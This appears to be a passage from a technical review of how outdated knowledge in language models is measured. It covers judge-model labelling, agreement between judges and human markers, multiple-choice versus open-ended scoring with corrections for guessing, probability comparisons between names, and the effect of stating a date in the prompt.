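Rules work better when every answer is a name. Elbadry and colleagues compare the whole name first, then its main words, then the surname, then single words, and stop at the first match. If a match is ambiguous, they treat the reply as matching nobody. Phan and Nguyen strip words such as "province" from the reply and treat two ways of placing a Vietnamese tone mark as the same spelling. Rules like these give the same result every time and contain no knowledge that could interfere with the marking. But they need a list of acceptable wordings, which is impractical when the answer is a description, such as how Kendra checks who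 may see a document.

### Three labels and the outdated response rate

Nakshatri and colleagues therefore use a judge model, a language model that marks another model's free-text answers against the answer key. Their judge is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It receives the question, the reply, the current answer and the answers from earlier documents, and it chooses one of three labels:

- **Current:** the reply agrees with the current answer.
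- **Outdated:** the reply agrees with an earlier answer.
- **Incorrect:** the reply agrees with neither.

The outdated response rate is the share of all open-ended answers that the judge labels outdated. In evolveQA it ranges from 23%, for Gemma 3 4B on the outbreak reports, to 55%, for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Amazon notices. Haiku's answers to the 530 Amazon questions work out at 120 current, 291 outdated and 119 incorrect. It gave outdated answers more than twice as often as answers that had never been right.

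A low rate of outdated answers isn't always a good sign, because a model has to know an old answer to repeat it. The last column of this table shows what share of answers were outdated, excluding the incorrect ones.

| Model and source | Current | Outdated | Incorrect | Outdated, of current and outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Amazon | 22.6% | 54.9% | 22.5% | 71% |
| GPT-5-mini, Amazon | 29.6% | 42.9% | 27.4% | 59% |
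| Gemma 3 4B, Amazon | 12.2% | 36.7% | 51.1% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini, WHO | 50.6% | 30.8% | 18.6% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 4B, WHO | 23.7% | 23.1% | 53.3% | 49% |

On the outbreak reports, GPT-5-mini has a higher outdated response rate than Gemma 3 4B, although it gives the current answer more than twice as often. Gemma's rate is low because more than half of its answers match nothing in the key. Among answers that were right at some date, Gemma's are more often outdated than GPT-5-mini's on both sources. Publishing the shares of current, outdated and wrong answers seems best, because readers can calculate either figure from them.

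A model can also give an outdated answer without remembering the old fact. At the end of August 2023 the current number of Kendra regions was 11, and every total from 4 to 10 had once been correct. A model that picked a number from 4 to 15 at random would give an outdated answer seven times in twelve and the current answer one time in twelve. Guessing therefore raises the outdated rate more on questions about running totals than on questions about facts that changed only once.

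### Answers that went out of date before or after the cut-off

The outdated label doesn't show when the old answer stopped being true. Elbadry and colleagues record this by comparing the dates of each holder's term with the model's cut-off. The table applies their labels to the team coached by A until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023 and C since 2023, for a question asked in 2026. D never coached the team. The table also lists the labels that evolveQA's rules would give, with the reference date at the cut-off.

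| Reply | Model with a 2022 cut-off | Under evolveQA's rules | Model with a 2024 cut-off | Under evolveQA's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stale recall: replaced before the cut-off | Outdated | Anachronism: replaced before the cut-off | Outdated |
| B | Obsolete-current: right at the cut-off, replaced since | Current | Anachronism | Outdated |
| C | Correct, despite the change after the cut-off | Incorrect | Correct | Current |
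| D | Confabulation: no such holder on record | Incorrect | Invented, but the fact hasn't changed since the cut-off | Incorrect |

The scheme separates two mistakes that look alike to a user. A model with a 2022 cut-off that names B only needs newer information, but one that names A has missed a change from before its cut-off. In Elbadry and colleagues' data, the six models named a former holder in 850 answers about facts that had changed since the cut-off. In 454 of these (53%), the person had left before the cut-off.

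The anachronism label measures staleness only for questions about the present, but Elbadry and colleagues ask about particular years between 2010 and 2026. If the question is who coached the team in 2015 and a model with a 2024 cut-off names B, its answer is also labeled an anachronism. But A was the coach in 2015, so the answer is too new, not outdated.

Elbadry and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it produces an answer. The classifiers distinguished stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 (0.5 is chance). The lowest figure, for Qwen-2.5-7B, is very uncertain because that model gave only 18 stale-recall answers. The classifiers can't replace an answer key because they need access to the model's internals and must be trained on labelled answers.

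### How often the judge agrees with people

Nakshatri and colleagues checked Claude Sonnet 4's labels on the same 100 question-answer pairs they used to check the questions. They report that the model was right 95.9% of the time, confused outdated with incorrect 2.7% of the time, and was completely wrong 1.35% of the time. These percentages match 71, 2 and 1 out of 74 and are impossible with a sample of 100, so they probably graded 74 answers. With 74 answers, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 89% to 99%.

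The sample also provides little evidence about the outdated label, which matters most here. Nakshatri and colleagues drew 50 answers that the judge had labelled current, 30 incorrect and only 20 outdated, although outdated is the most common label for most models in the full test. If both of the confused answers were among those 20, one outdated label in ten would be wrong. A better sample would contain at least as many outdated answers as current ones.

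Because judge models may favour answers from their own family, Nakshatri and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini mark the four Claude models' answers again. They found a consistent pattern, but the percentages suggest that GPT-4.1-mini marked only about half of the questions. For the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Azure, it labelled 28.89% of the answers current, 47.78% outdated and 23.33% incorrect. The full Azure set for that model has 183 questions, and no whole number out of 183 gives 28.89%. Counts of 26, 43 and 21 out of 90 would give all three percentages.

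The same model's figures fit 85 outbreak questions instead of 149, and 265 Amazon questions instead of 486. Most of its scores on the superseding subset, the questions whose multiple-choice options include a once-valid answer, imply the same totals. GPT-4.1-mini therefore probably marked only that subset. A few of the subset scores fit slightly different totals, so the two judges may not have marked exactly the same questions.

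If the inference is right, the fair comparison is with Claude Sonnet 4's marks on the subset, not the full set. The table shows the share of answers labelled current, first by Claude Sonnet 4 and second by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Tested model | Amazon | Azure | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 25.3% → 29.4% | 23.3% → 28.9% | 31.0% → 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 19.8% → 25.9% | 18.9% → 20.0% | 25.9% → 42.4% |
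| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.9% → 21.9% | 13.3% → 25.3% | 24.1% → 29.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.5% → 26.8% | 15.8% → 25.3% | 28.9% → 37.1% |

GPT-4.1-mini gave the higher score in all twelve cases, by 1 to 16 points and by about 7 on average. Favouritism by the Claude judge would have produced the opposite result. GPT-4.1-mini was also more generous on the control set, but only by about 3 points on average, so it probably accepts some answers about changed facts that Claude Sonnet 4 calls outdated or incorrect. Nobody compared GPT-4.1-mini's labels with human ones, so it isn't clear which judge is more accurate. The choice of judge affects the ranking. On Azure, the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes second of the four models with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and last with GPT-4.1-mini.

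Marking old answers is also hard for people. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) used a judge to label answers about reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy as timely, superseded or unclear. Two PhD students independently labelled 200 of the answers and agreed on only 76%. After another person settled the 48 disagreements, the judge matched the final labels 92.5% of the time.

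A judge from a different model family agreed almost perfectly with the original judge on 840 medical answers (0.93 on a scale that corrects for chance). The two students reached only 0.62 on their sample. The samples differ, but the gap is a reason not to treat agreement between judge models as proof that their labels are right, since the judges may make the same mistakes.

### When the judge's own knowledge gets in the way

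A judge model also has parametric knowledge, which may conflict with the answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how judges handle such conflicts by replacing the right answer in the key with a wrong one. The replacement was either a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, or a plausible wrong answer. A judge that follows its instructions should then accept replies that match the new key and reject the others. The table shows the judges' accuracy on questions from FreshQA.

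| Judge | Random: original key | Random: replaced key | Plausible: original key | Plausible: replaced key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 64.3% | 98.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.1% | 100% | 99.7% |

The plausible replacements are closer to a real change, such as a new coach or a new limit. For these, GPT-4o lost about 8 points and GPT-5 almost nothing. The loss was also smaller on questions about fast-changing facts than on questions about stable ones, perhaps because the judges had weaker beliefs about the fast-changing facts. The biggest losses came from rejecting replies that matched the replaced key. In a staleness test, that error would penalise a model whose knowledge is more recent than the judge's.

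Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the key reduced the loss from 8.4 to 7.4 points for plausible replacements and from 32.8 to 21.5 for random ones. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the loss to 2.1 points for plausible replacements but raised it to 35.0 for random ones.

*Task Matters* (2025) also reports that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when it marked answers. It suggests that stronger models may be worse, based on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in another task. Lee and colleagues provide better evidence about judges because they tested marking directly, and they found GPT-5 nearly immune to this bias.

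For evolveQA, the more likely conflict is that the judge's training data is newer than the answer key. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, has a stated cut-off of January 2025, later than all the reference dates in the set. If a limit rose in late 2024, the judge may rely on the new figure from its training data and mark the older one outdated, even though the key lists it as current. Lee and colleagues did not test Claude Sonnet 4, so the size of this effect is unknown.

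A test builder can check the judge for labelling errors without human markers by giving it the answers in the key as if they were a model's replies. The judge should label every current answer current and every earlier answer outdated, so any other label is an error.

### Refusals, hedges and replies that give both facts

Under evolveQA's three labels, "I don't know" is incorrect because it matches nothing in the answer key, so a model that declines to answer gets the same label as one that invents an answer. Pęzik and colleagues avoid this by having their judge identify refusals and evasive replies separately. On news questions from after each model's last measured drop in knowledge, Gemma 3 27B refused 46% of the time and Gemma 3 4B 13%.

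Refusals can also make a model look less stale than it is. The OLMo2 models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested refused more than half of the prompts after instruction training, and those refusals alone could cut the outdated response rate by about half. The rate is therefore worth reporting both for all replies and for only those that give an answer.

A hedged reply, such as "It was 7 when I last had information, but that may have changed", gives an outdated answer with a warning. Elbadry and colleagues count a reply as a refusal only if it names nobody in the record, so a hedged name still counts as an answer. This is the right rule for measuring what a model knows, but a marker should also record the hedge when measuring how often a model misleads people.

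Replies that give both the old and the new fact are the hardest to mark. Phan and Nguyen label a reply correct if it names only the new province, outdated if it names only the old one, both if it names both, and other for anything else. Their main score counts only replies that give the new name alone. They added two measures after the main design was fixed, "old only" and "new first". Bình Dương province, now part of Ho Chi Minh City, shows how these measures treat different replies:

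| Reply | New alone | Old only | New first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho Chi Minh City | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bình Dương | No | Yes | No |
| Ho Chi Minh City, formerly Bình Dương | No | No | Yes |
| Bình Dương, which is now part of Ho Chi Minh City | No | No | No |

The last reply is right and would not mislead anyone, but it does not count as a success on either measure. The difference can be large. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in 2% of its replies to plain questions but mentioned it in 86%. "Old only" is the best measure of the harm, because those replies give the user no sign that the answer is out of date.

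Phan and Nguyen also checked their program by labeling 200 replies themselves without seeing its labels. Their labels matched the program's on 93% and 92% of the replies. Most of the disagreements were over replies that named both provinces, because the program goes by the first province named, whereas a person goes by the final answer. Phan and Nguyen judged that about a third of the sampled replies that put the old name first gave the new province as their answer.

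A judge model can apply the same marking rule that people use. In *BlindToChange* (2026), a judge model marked replies about people who had died or left office. Replies to indirect questions were the hardest to mark, because most of the correct ones still mentioned the person and added a note about the change. One author labelled 400 of these replies without seeing the judge's verdicts and disagreed with the judge on four.

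## How the format changes the score

A model's score on the same facts changes with the question format. Nakshatri and colleagues tested twelve models on changing facts. Depending on the model and the source, the models correctly answered 12 to 51% of the open-ended questions and 53 to 76% of the multiple-choice questions. They got both answers right in 33 to 68% of the yes/no pairs. The table gives the scores of six models on the Amazon notices and the WHO outbreak reports.

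| Model | Amazon, open-ended | Amazon, multiple-choice | Amazon, pairs | WHO, open-ended | WHO, multiple-choice | WHO, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 29.6% | 60.0% | 42.7% | 50.6% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 27.0% | 63.3% | 42.6% | 38.4% | 73.1% | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22.6% | 67.7% | 37.8% | 33.3% | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17.1% | 68.3% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 68.7% | 56.7% |
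| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4% | 61.8% | 35.8% | 27.4% | 67.4% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.2% | 52.9% | 35.5% | 23.7% | 63.2% | 41.9% |

The models' ranking also depends on the format. On the Amazon questions, GPT-5-mini has the best open-ended score of the twelve models (29.62%) and the second-worst multiple-choice score (59.96%). Llama 4 Scout has the best multiple-choice score but comes ninth on open-ended questions. On these questions, the rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) is about 0.1 between open-ended and multiple-choice scores, and about 0.8 between open-ended scores and pair accuracy.

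GPT-5-mini has trouble with multiple choice only on changing facts, and the wrong options are the most likely cause. On Amazon facts that didn't change, it has the third-highest multiple-choice score. Many of the other differences in rank mean little, because eight of the twelve models have Amazon multiple-choice scores between 61.8 and 66.3%. With about 500 questions, sampling error alone can move a score by about 4 points either way.

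### Correcting for guessing

Some of the gap between formats is luck, because a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions and of yes/no pairs right. The usual correction supposes that the model knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses on the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing right:

$$\text{score} = k + (1 - k)\,c \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{\text{score} - c}{1 - c}$$

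For the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Amazon questions, with *c* at 25%, this gives:

$$k_{\text{multiple-choice}} = \frac{63.33 - 25}{75} = 51.1\%, \qquad k_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{42.64 - 25}{75} = 23.5\%$$

The open-ended score, 26.95%, needs almost no correction for guessing because a random guess is rarely right. On the pairs, where the model only has to confirm a fact, it scores 16 points higher than on the open-ended questions before the correction. After the correction it scores 3 points lower, a difference well within sampling error. The lead of multiple choice shrinks from 36 points to 24.

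The same calculation can be done for all twelve models on all three sources, giving 36 comparisons. Uncorrected pair accuracy is higher than open-ended accuracy in all 36, by 10 to 30 points. After the correction, it is higher in 19 and lower in 17. On the Amazon questions, corrected pair accuracy is within about 6 points of open-ended accuracy for every model. On the WHO reports, some models still do clearly better on pairs, including both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which score about 18 points higher. Multiple-choice accuracy stays above open-ended accuracy in every comparison, by 13 to 45 points.

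### What the correction assumes

The formula assumes that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, always recognises the facts it knows, and otherwise guesses evenly among four options. The number of options in evolveQA is uncertain. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 51% with four options, 45% with three and 54% with five. It would drop to 27%, the same as the open-ended score, only with two options, which is unlikely because Nakshatri and colleagues describe more than one distractor per question.

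The assumption that the model guesses evenly matters more. The table shows what Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Amazon scores would mean if the model behaved differently when it doesn't know the answer.

| Format | Behaviour without the fact | Chance of being right by luck | Estimated knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | Guesses evenly among four options | 25% | 51% |
| Multiple-choice | Rules out one wrong option, then guesses | 33% | 45% |
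| Multiple-choice | Rules out two wrong options, then guesses | 50% | 27% |
| Multiple-choice | Always picks an old answer | 0% | 63% |
| Yes/no pair | Guesses evenly | 25% | 24% |
| Yes/no pair | Says yes 80% of the time, whatever the proposal | 16% | 32% |
| Yes/no pair | Always says yes, or always no | 0% | 43% |

The yes/no pairs lose their advantage only if the model guesses yes and no equally often. If it leans strongly towards yes, it gets fewer pairs right by luck, so the same score reflects more knowledge. The same is true if it firmly believes the old fact, because it then fails the pair every time instead of passing 25% of the time by guessing.

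There is little evidence on whether models lean towards yes or no. Nakshatri and colleagues published separate acceptance rates for true and false proposals only for Gemma 3 4B, which leans towards yes, and only on facts that didn't change. Sobhani and colleagues tested nine recent models on Bangladeshi customs rules and found a related weakness. The models identified the version of a rule in force from an implied date up to 59.7% of the time, but noticed that they had been given the wrong version at most 26.7% of the time. This evidence is indirect, because a passage in the prompt influences a model more than a proposal in a question does. But it suggests that models find it harder to reject a wrong version than to find the right one. If so, the 25% allowance for luck on the pairs is too high.

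Correcting a score also increases its sampling error, by a third when *c* is 25%. The pair accuracy of 42.64% comes from 469 pairs and could be off by about 4.5 points, so the corrected score of 23.5% could be off by about 6. It is safest to publish a corrected score next to the raw one and to show the correction under more than one assumption.

### When an old answer is among the options

Every model's multiple-choice score was 2 to 15 points lower on the questions whose options include an answer that used to be correct than on the full set. GPT-4.1-mini lost 15 points on the Amazon questions and almost as many on the WHO reports, and GPT-5-mini lost 15 on the Azure updates. The largest loss in open-ended accuracy was 9 points.

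The full set includes these questions, so comparing them with the rest shows the effect more clearly. The table compares the two groups for five models on the Amazon questions, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Multiple-choice, old answer offered | Multiple-choice, no old answer | Open-ended, old answer offered in the multiple-choice version | Open-ended, no old answer |
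|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 51% | 78% | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 75% | 21% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48% | 80% | 18% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59% | 79% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 65% | 12% | 13% |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most of the gap between the formats comes from questions that don't offer an old answer. On these, its multiple-choice score after correction for guessing is 71%, 42 points above its open-ended score on the same facts. On questions that do offer an old answer, the corrected score is 35%, only 10 points above the open-ended score. The pattern is the same for GPT-5-mini, with gaps of 27 and 9 points.

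There are at least two possible reasons for this. Wrong options that were never true may be easy to rule out, so the model needs less knowledge to find the right one. Some of these questions also have several valid answers, such as the three ways Kendra controls access. If the answer key combines all three, the judge could mark an open-ended reply that names only one as outdated, whereas the multiple-choice version lists the full answer as an option.

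The second reason is that some answers marked outdated may still be true. Nakshatri and colleagues expect facts with several valid answers to be easier, because a model has more ways to be right. However, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B did no better on open-ended questions about these facts than on those about other facts. An evaluator could test whether marking explains this by rereading the replies marked outdated for these facts and counting how many gave an answer that was still true.

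### Does the right choice show that the model knew?

Nakshatri and colleagues conclude from the gap between formats that models contain the newer fact but often fail to produce it unless it appears among the options. In their most direct test, they took the questions to which a model had given an outdated open-ended answer and checked its answers to the multiple-choice versions. They report that, averaged over the twelve models, the multiple-choice answer was correct in 45.2% of these cases for Amazon, 41.3% for Azure and 32.4% for the WHO.

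A model that guessed evenly among four options would be right 25% of the time, and the WHO result is only slightly better than that. But 25% is too high a baseline for a model that tends to pick the old answer. A model that has just given 7 as the number of Kendra regions will probably pick 7 again when it appears among the options. If a model always picked the old answer unless it knew the current one, none of its correct answers would be lucky guesses, and the reported shares would need no correction.

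| Source | Right choice after an outdated answer | Estimated knowledge, if the model otherwise guesses evenly | Estimated knowledge, if it otherwise picks the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 45.2% | 27% | 45% |
| Azure | 41.3% | 22% | 41% |
| WHO | 32.4% | 10% | 32% |

It isn't entirely clear what these percentages are shares of. The paper's wording suggests shares of the outdated answers, but that is hard to reconcile with the other scores. On the WHO reports, the models gave outdated answers to 36% of the open-ended questions on average, and chose the right option in 70% of all the multiple-choice questions. If they were right only 32% of the time after an outdated answer, they must have been right about 92% of the time on the remaining questions, even though nearly half of their open-ended answers to those questions had never been true.

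The figures are easier to reconcile if they are shares of the right choices, meaning that 32% of the right choices on the WHO reports followed an outdated open-ended answer. The models would then have picked the right option after roughly 60 to 65% of their outdated answers on all three sources. That would be stronger evidence that the models hold knowledge they don't state than the published percentages suggest. A table counting right and wrong choices after current, outdated and incorrect answers would show whether this reading is correct.

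A high multiple-choice score doesn't prove that the model could have answered without the options, because the options themselves carry information. A model that thinks Kendra is in 7 regions can infer from the options 5, 7 and 11 that the number may have risen.

Park and colleagues' results raise the same doubt. When they asked eleven models about facts from particular years, the models got worse at producing answers for the most recent years. Their scores on multiple-choice and true/false questions held up, and on general facts they seemed to rise. The models may have recognised recent facts that they couldn't produce, but the wrong options in that set are easy to eliminate, so they could also have chosen correctly without knowing the facts.

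An evaluator could measure how much the options reveal the answer by asking the question again with the current answer replaced by a false one that looks just as new. For Kendra, the second version could offer 12 instead of 11. If a model that gave the old answer picks 12 about as often as it picked 11, it is reacting to the options. If it returns to 7 when 11 is missing, it probably knew something about 11.

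### Comparing the probabilities of two answers

Hossain and colleagues avoid option lists by comparing the probabilities of the old and the new office-holder's name. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. The score for a name *a* after a question *q* is the average logarithm of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$s(a, q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

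Here *n* is the number of tokens in the name. Averaging keeps a long name from scoring lower just because it has more tokens. A record counts as a conflict if the old name scores higher without a date in the question and the new name scores higher with one. The new name's score with the date must also be at least −3, a typical probability of about 5% per token. Hossain and colleagues treat a new name below this level as unknown to the model and leave the record out.

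The table gives the results for the four models. The last column is worked out from the published counts.

| Model | Old name preferred, of all 8,746 records | Records where the new name counts as known | Conflicts, of records where the new name counts as known | Conflicts, of records where the old name is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% | 5% |
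| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13% |

The headline range of 4.1 to 10.3% is far lower than evolveQA's 32 to 45%, but the two have different denominators. Hossain and colleagues divide by all the records where the model counts as knowing the new name, including those where it already prefers that name. Nakshatri and colleagues, if we read their text in the natural way, divide by the questions to which the model gave an outdated answer. The last column is closer to evolveQA's measure because it divides by the records in which the model prefers the old name. Its range of 2 to 13% is still much lower than evolveQA's, so the denominators explain only part of the gap.

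A more important reason is probably that a preference for the old name is often not evidence of what the model knows. Models preferred the old name barely more than 50% of the time, the rate expected if they had never seen either name. Many of those records therefore reflect ignorance, and adding a date to the question can't elicit a name the model never learned. In evolveQA, a model that gives an outdated open-ended answer has produced the old fact itself, which is better evidence that it knows something about the subject.

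The tests also differ in what counts as knowing the new fact. In evolveQA, a model only has to pick it from a list, whereas here the new name has to become fairly probable and overtake the old one. The models matter too. Hossain and colleagues tested base models (models not yet trained to answer questions) with at most 8 billion parameters. The share of conflicts was higher in models that knew more of the new names, so it may be higher still in large models. But this is only a guess, because the four models also differ in training data and cut-off date.

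The choice of −3 as the threshold affects the figures but not the overall picture. With a stricter threshold of −2, a probability of about 14% per token, the share of conflicts among known records is 6.9 to 13.9%. With a looser one of −4, about 2% per token, it is 3.1 to 8.7%. Averaging over tokens may also count some names as known when they aren't, because the later parts of a name are often easy to predict from the first. A stricter threshold would remove some of these.

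### Probability and free text disagree

Hossain and colleagues also let the models answer freely on 229 of the conflict records. By definition, the old name had scored higher than the new one in each of these when the question had no date. The table shows the models' answers to the plain question.

| Model | Records | New name | Old name | Someone or something else | No name, only a description |
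|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 32 | 3% | 0% | 50% | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39 | 21% | 10% | 33% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 71 | 0% | 7% | 56% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87 | 5% | 5% | 25% | 66% |

In free text, the models rarely gave either name. Many replies were descriptions, such as the statement that Sri Lanka's head of state is the President. Qwen-2.5-7B wrote the new name in 8 replies and the old one in 4, although it had scored the old name higher on all 39 records. Adding a date restored the new name in 61 to 81% of conflicts when the names were scored by probability, but in only 1 to 15% of the free replies.

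Hossain and colleagues therefore treat free text as a poor test of base models and keep the probability scores as their main evidence. That is reasonable for their purpose of finding where in the network a preference arises. But the conflict rate doesn't estimate how often users receive an outdated answer, because comparing two names shows which one the model gives the higher probability, even when it would have named neither.

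### Late-2026 models on a reform they know

Because evolveQA's questions aren't public, the nearest evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from Phan and Nguyen. They counted a model as knowing about the Vietnamese reform if it named the right new province for at least half of the test wards when the question mentioned the reform. A few of the 20 models that passed may have done so partly by guessing.

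On short-answer questions that mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of these 20 models gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. The other six were Muse-Glimmer-30B (55%), Claude Opus 5.5 (52%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (51%), Grok-4.7 (41%), Tencent's HY4 (29%) and GPT-6-Luna (24%). Muse-Glimmer-30B's chat software adds the current date to the prompt.

Multiple choice didn't rescue them. Phan and Nguyen also gave four late-2026 models that know the reform a mostly multiple-choice set of questions about wards whose name and province had both changed. The multiple-choice questions again included the old answer among the options. The results for questions with no mention of the reform or a date were:

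| Model | Correct | Outdated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0% | 621 of 624 answers |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 566 of 624 answers |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1% | Not given for these questions |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | Not given for these questions |

On the multiple-choice questions, three of the four models scored far below the roughly 25% expected from blind guessing. This is direct evidence that 25% can be much too high a baseline when the options include an outdated answer. A model that has learned the outdated answer as current, or merely tends to produce it, picks it from the list.

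These results fit only half of Nakshatri and colleagues' account. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has learned much of the reform, since it names the new province of more than two-thirds of the merged wards when the question mentions the reform. A model can therefore hold a newer fact without stating it. But a list of options didn't elicit the newer fact, so anyone using multiple choice to find hidden knowledge would have concluded that DeepSeek had none.

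The set doesn't allow a clean comparison of formats. Phan and Nguyen report its multiple-choice and short-answer results together, and it also asks for the names of new wards, which DeepSeek and Haiku 5.5 mostly don't know. The old place names in the questions probably also favour the old answer. To compare the formats properly, an evaluator would have to ask each model the same questions in short-answer, multiple-choice and yes/no form, and offer the old answer in the multiple-choice and yes/no versions.

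## Stating the date in the prompt

The questions Phan and Nguyen asked in that test did not mention a date or the reform. For some models, adding a few words to specify the time a question is about raises the share of current answers from almost none to all. A staleness score therefore depends on whether the prompt states a date, which date, and where it appears.

### What the plain and dated questions measure

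Suppose a company replaced its chief executive in March 2026. If the prompt is "Who is the chief executive?", the model has to infer the date the question refers to. "As of May 2026, who is the chief executive?" states it. A model that gives the old name to the plain question and the new name to the dated one has learned the new fact but doesn't use it by default. A model that gives the old name both times probably hasn't learned about the change, although adding a date doesn't always get a model to use a fact it has learned.

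The plain question is right for estimating how often users get outdated answers, since people presumably seldom add the date when they ask about the present. The dated question is better for finding out what is in the weights. It is also needed when the answer key is for a past date. Kendra, for example, was available in 5 regions at the end of May 2021 and in 11 at the end of August 2023. Someone who asks in 2026 how many regions have Kendra, without giving a date, is asking about 2026, so a key with either earlier count is correct only if the question gives the date of that count.

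### The year a model assumes

Without a date in the prompt, a model has to rely on its own estimate of the current date. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured this estimate in two ways. They asked models for the current year. They also gave models openings such as "In 1960 there", varying the year, and checked whether the most likely next word was in the past tense ("was") or the present or future ("is", "will"). The year at which the preference switches is the current year implied by the model's choice of tense.

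Across 13 models without instruction training, the implied year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training text. The direct question worked badly on these models. The two OLMo2 models gave years averaging between 2011 and 2016, although their training text ran to the end of 2023. After instruction training, both answered 2023 every time. So if someone asks such a model in 2026 who holds an office now, it may treat "now" as 2023.

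Stating the date in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's question) corrected the year the models gave when asked, but not the year implied by their verb tenses. The first matched the stated year for 94.6% of 351 target years, and the second for only 1.7%. Verb tense isn't factual knowledge, but the experiments on Vietnam's provinces showed a similar result with facts.

### Four results that seem to disagree

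Four sets of researchers added a date to closed-book questions and got very different results.

| Source | Date in the prompt | Cases counted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (EvolvingQA) | The month of the newest training text | All questions, one small model | Clearly lower scores |
| Nakshatri and colleagues (evolveQA) | A random date before the model's cut-off | All evolving facts, twelve models | Accuracy changed by −4.5 to +4.7 points |
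| Hossain and colleagues | A date in the new office-holder's term | Only cases where another dated question had already favoured the new name | New name restored in 61 to 81% |
| Phan and Nguyen (ViAdminShift) | A fixed date after the reform | Models that know the reform | Up to 100% current answers |

EvolvingQA (2023) put "As of May 2023," or the same phrase with the matching month, in front of every question. The model had 737 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and gave the exact answer to only about 2 to 6% of the questions even without the date. When a question asked for a date, the model tended to repeat the one in the prompt. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models that can follow instructions.

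In evolveQA, stating the date raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and source, lowered it in 8 and left it unchanged in 3. The average change was a gain of about 0.9 points. The largest changes were on the outbreak reports, where GPT-5-mini lost 4.5 points and Gemma 3 4B gained 4.7, or seven or eight questions each. Gains on the Amazon notices were small but more consistent, with eleven models improving and none getting worse.

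The choice of date probably explains much of this. Nakshatri and colleagues picked a random date before the model's cut-off, within the time frame of the question, and they don't describe changing the answer key to match. If the prompt for the Kendra question gives the date as 31 May 2021, a model that follows it should answer 5. But a key for August 2023 lists 5 as outdated, so the model could be marked wrong for following the prompt. The current answer is correct only if the date in the prompt is after the latest change.

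Hossain and colleagues chose dates for which the new name was right. Putting "In [date]:" in front of the plain question restored the new name in 61 to 81% of the conflicts, the cases where the question "As of [date], who was..." had already favoured it. This shows that a date usually still works when its wording changes, but not that a date corrects most outdated answers. The restored cases make up between about 1% (Qwen-2.5-1.5B) and 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) of all the records in which a model preferred the old name. The share that the second wording corrects could be somewhat higher, because it may also have worked on records outside the conflicts.

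In the same experiment, an instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact restored the new name in only 15 to 42% of the selected cases. This may be because the model still has to decide what date "current" refers to.

### A date after the reform

The ViAdminShift experiment comes closest to a clean test because the date in the prompt falls after the change and the researchers knew which models had learned of it. They asked about at least 80 old wards whose province had merged into one with a different name. Each question came in three versions: plain, with "as of" and a recent month, and with the words "after the 2025 reorganisation". The researchers used the third version to decide which models counted as knowing about the reform.

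On the plain questions, 14 of the 20 models that passed had stayed at 11% or less. With the date, six of the 20 reached 100%. For 16 models, the date worked about as well as naming the reform, with differences of at most 13 points. It was weaker for the other four:

| Model | New province alone, with a date | New province alone, with the reform named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45% | 68% |
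| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14% | 60% |

Stating the date helped Opus 4.8 more than its score shows. It cut the share of replies that gave only the old province from 92% to 10%, but 72% of the replies to dated prompts named both provinces, with the old one first.

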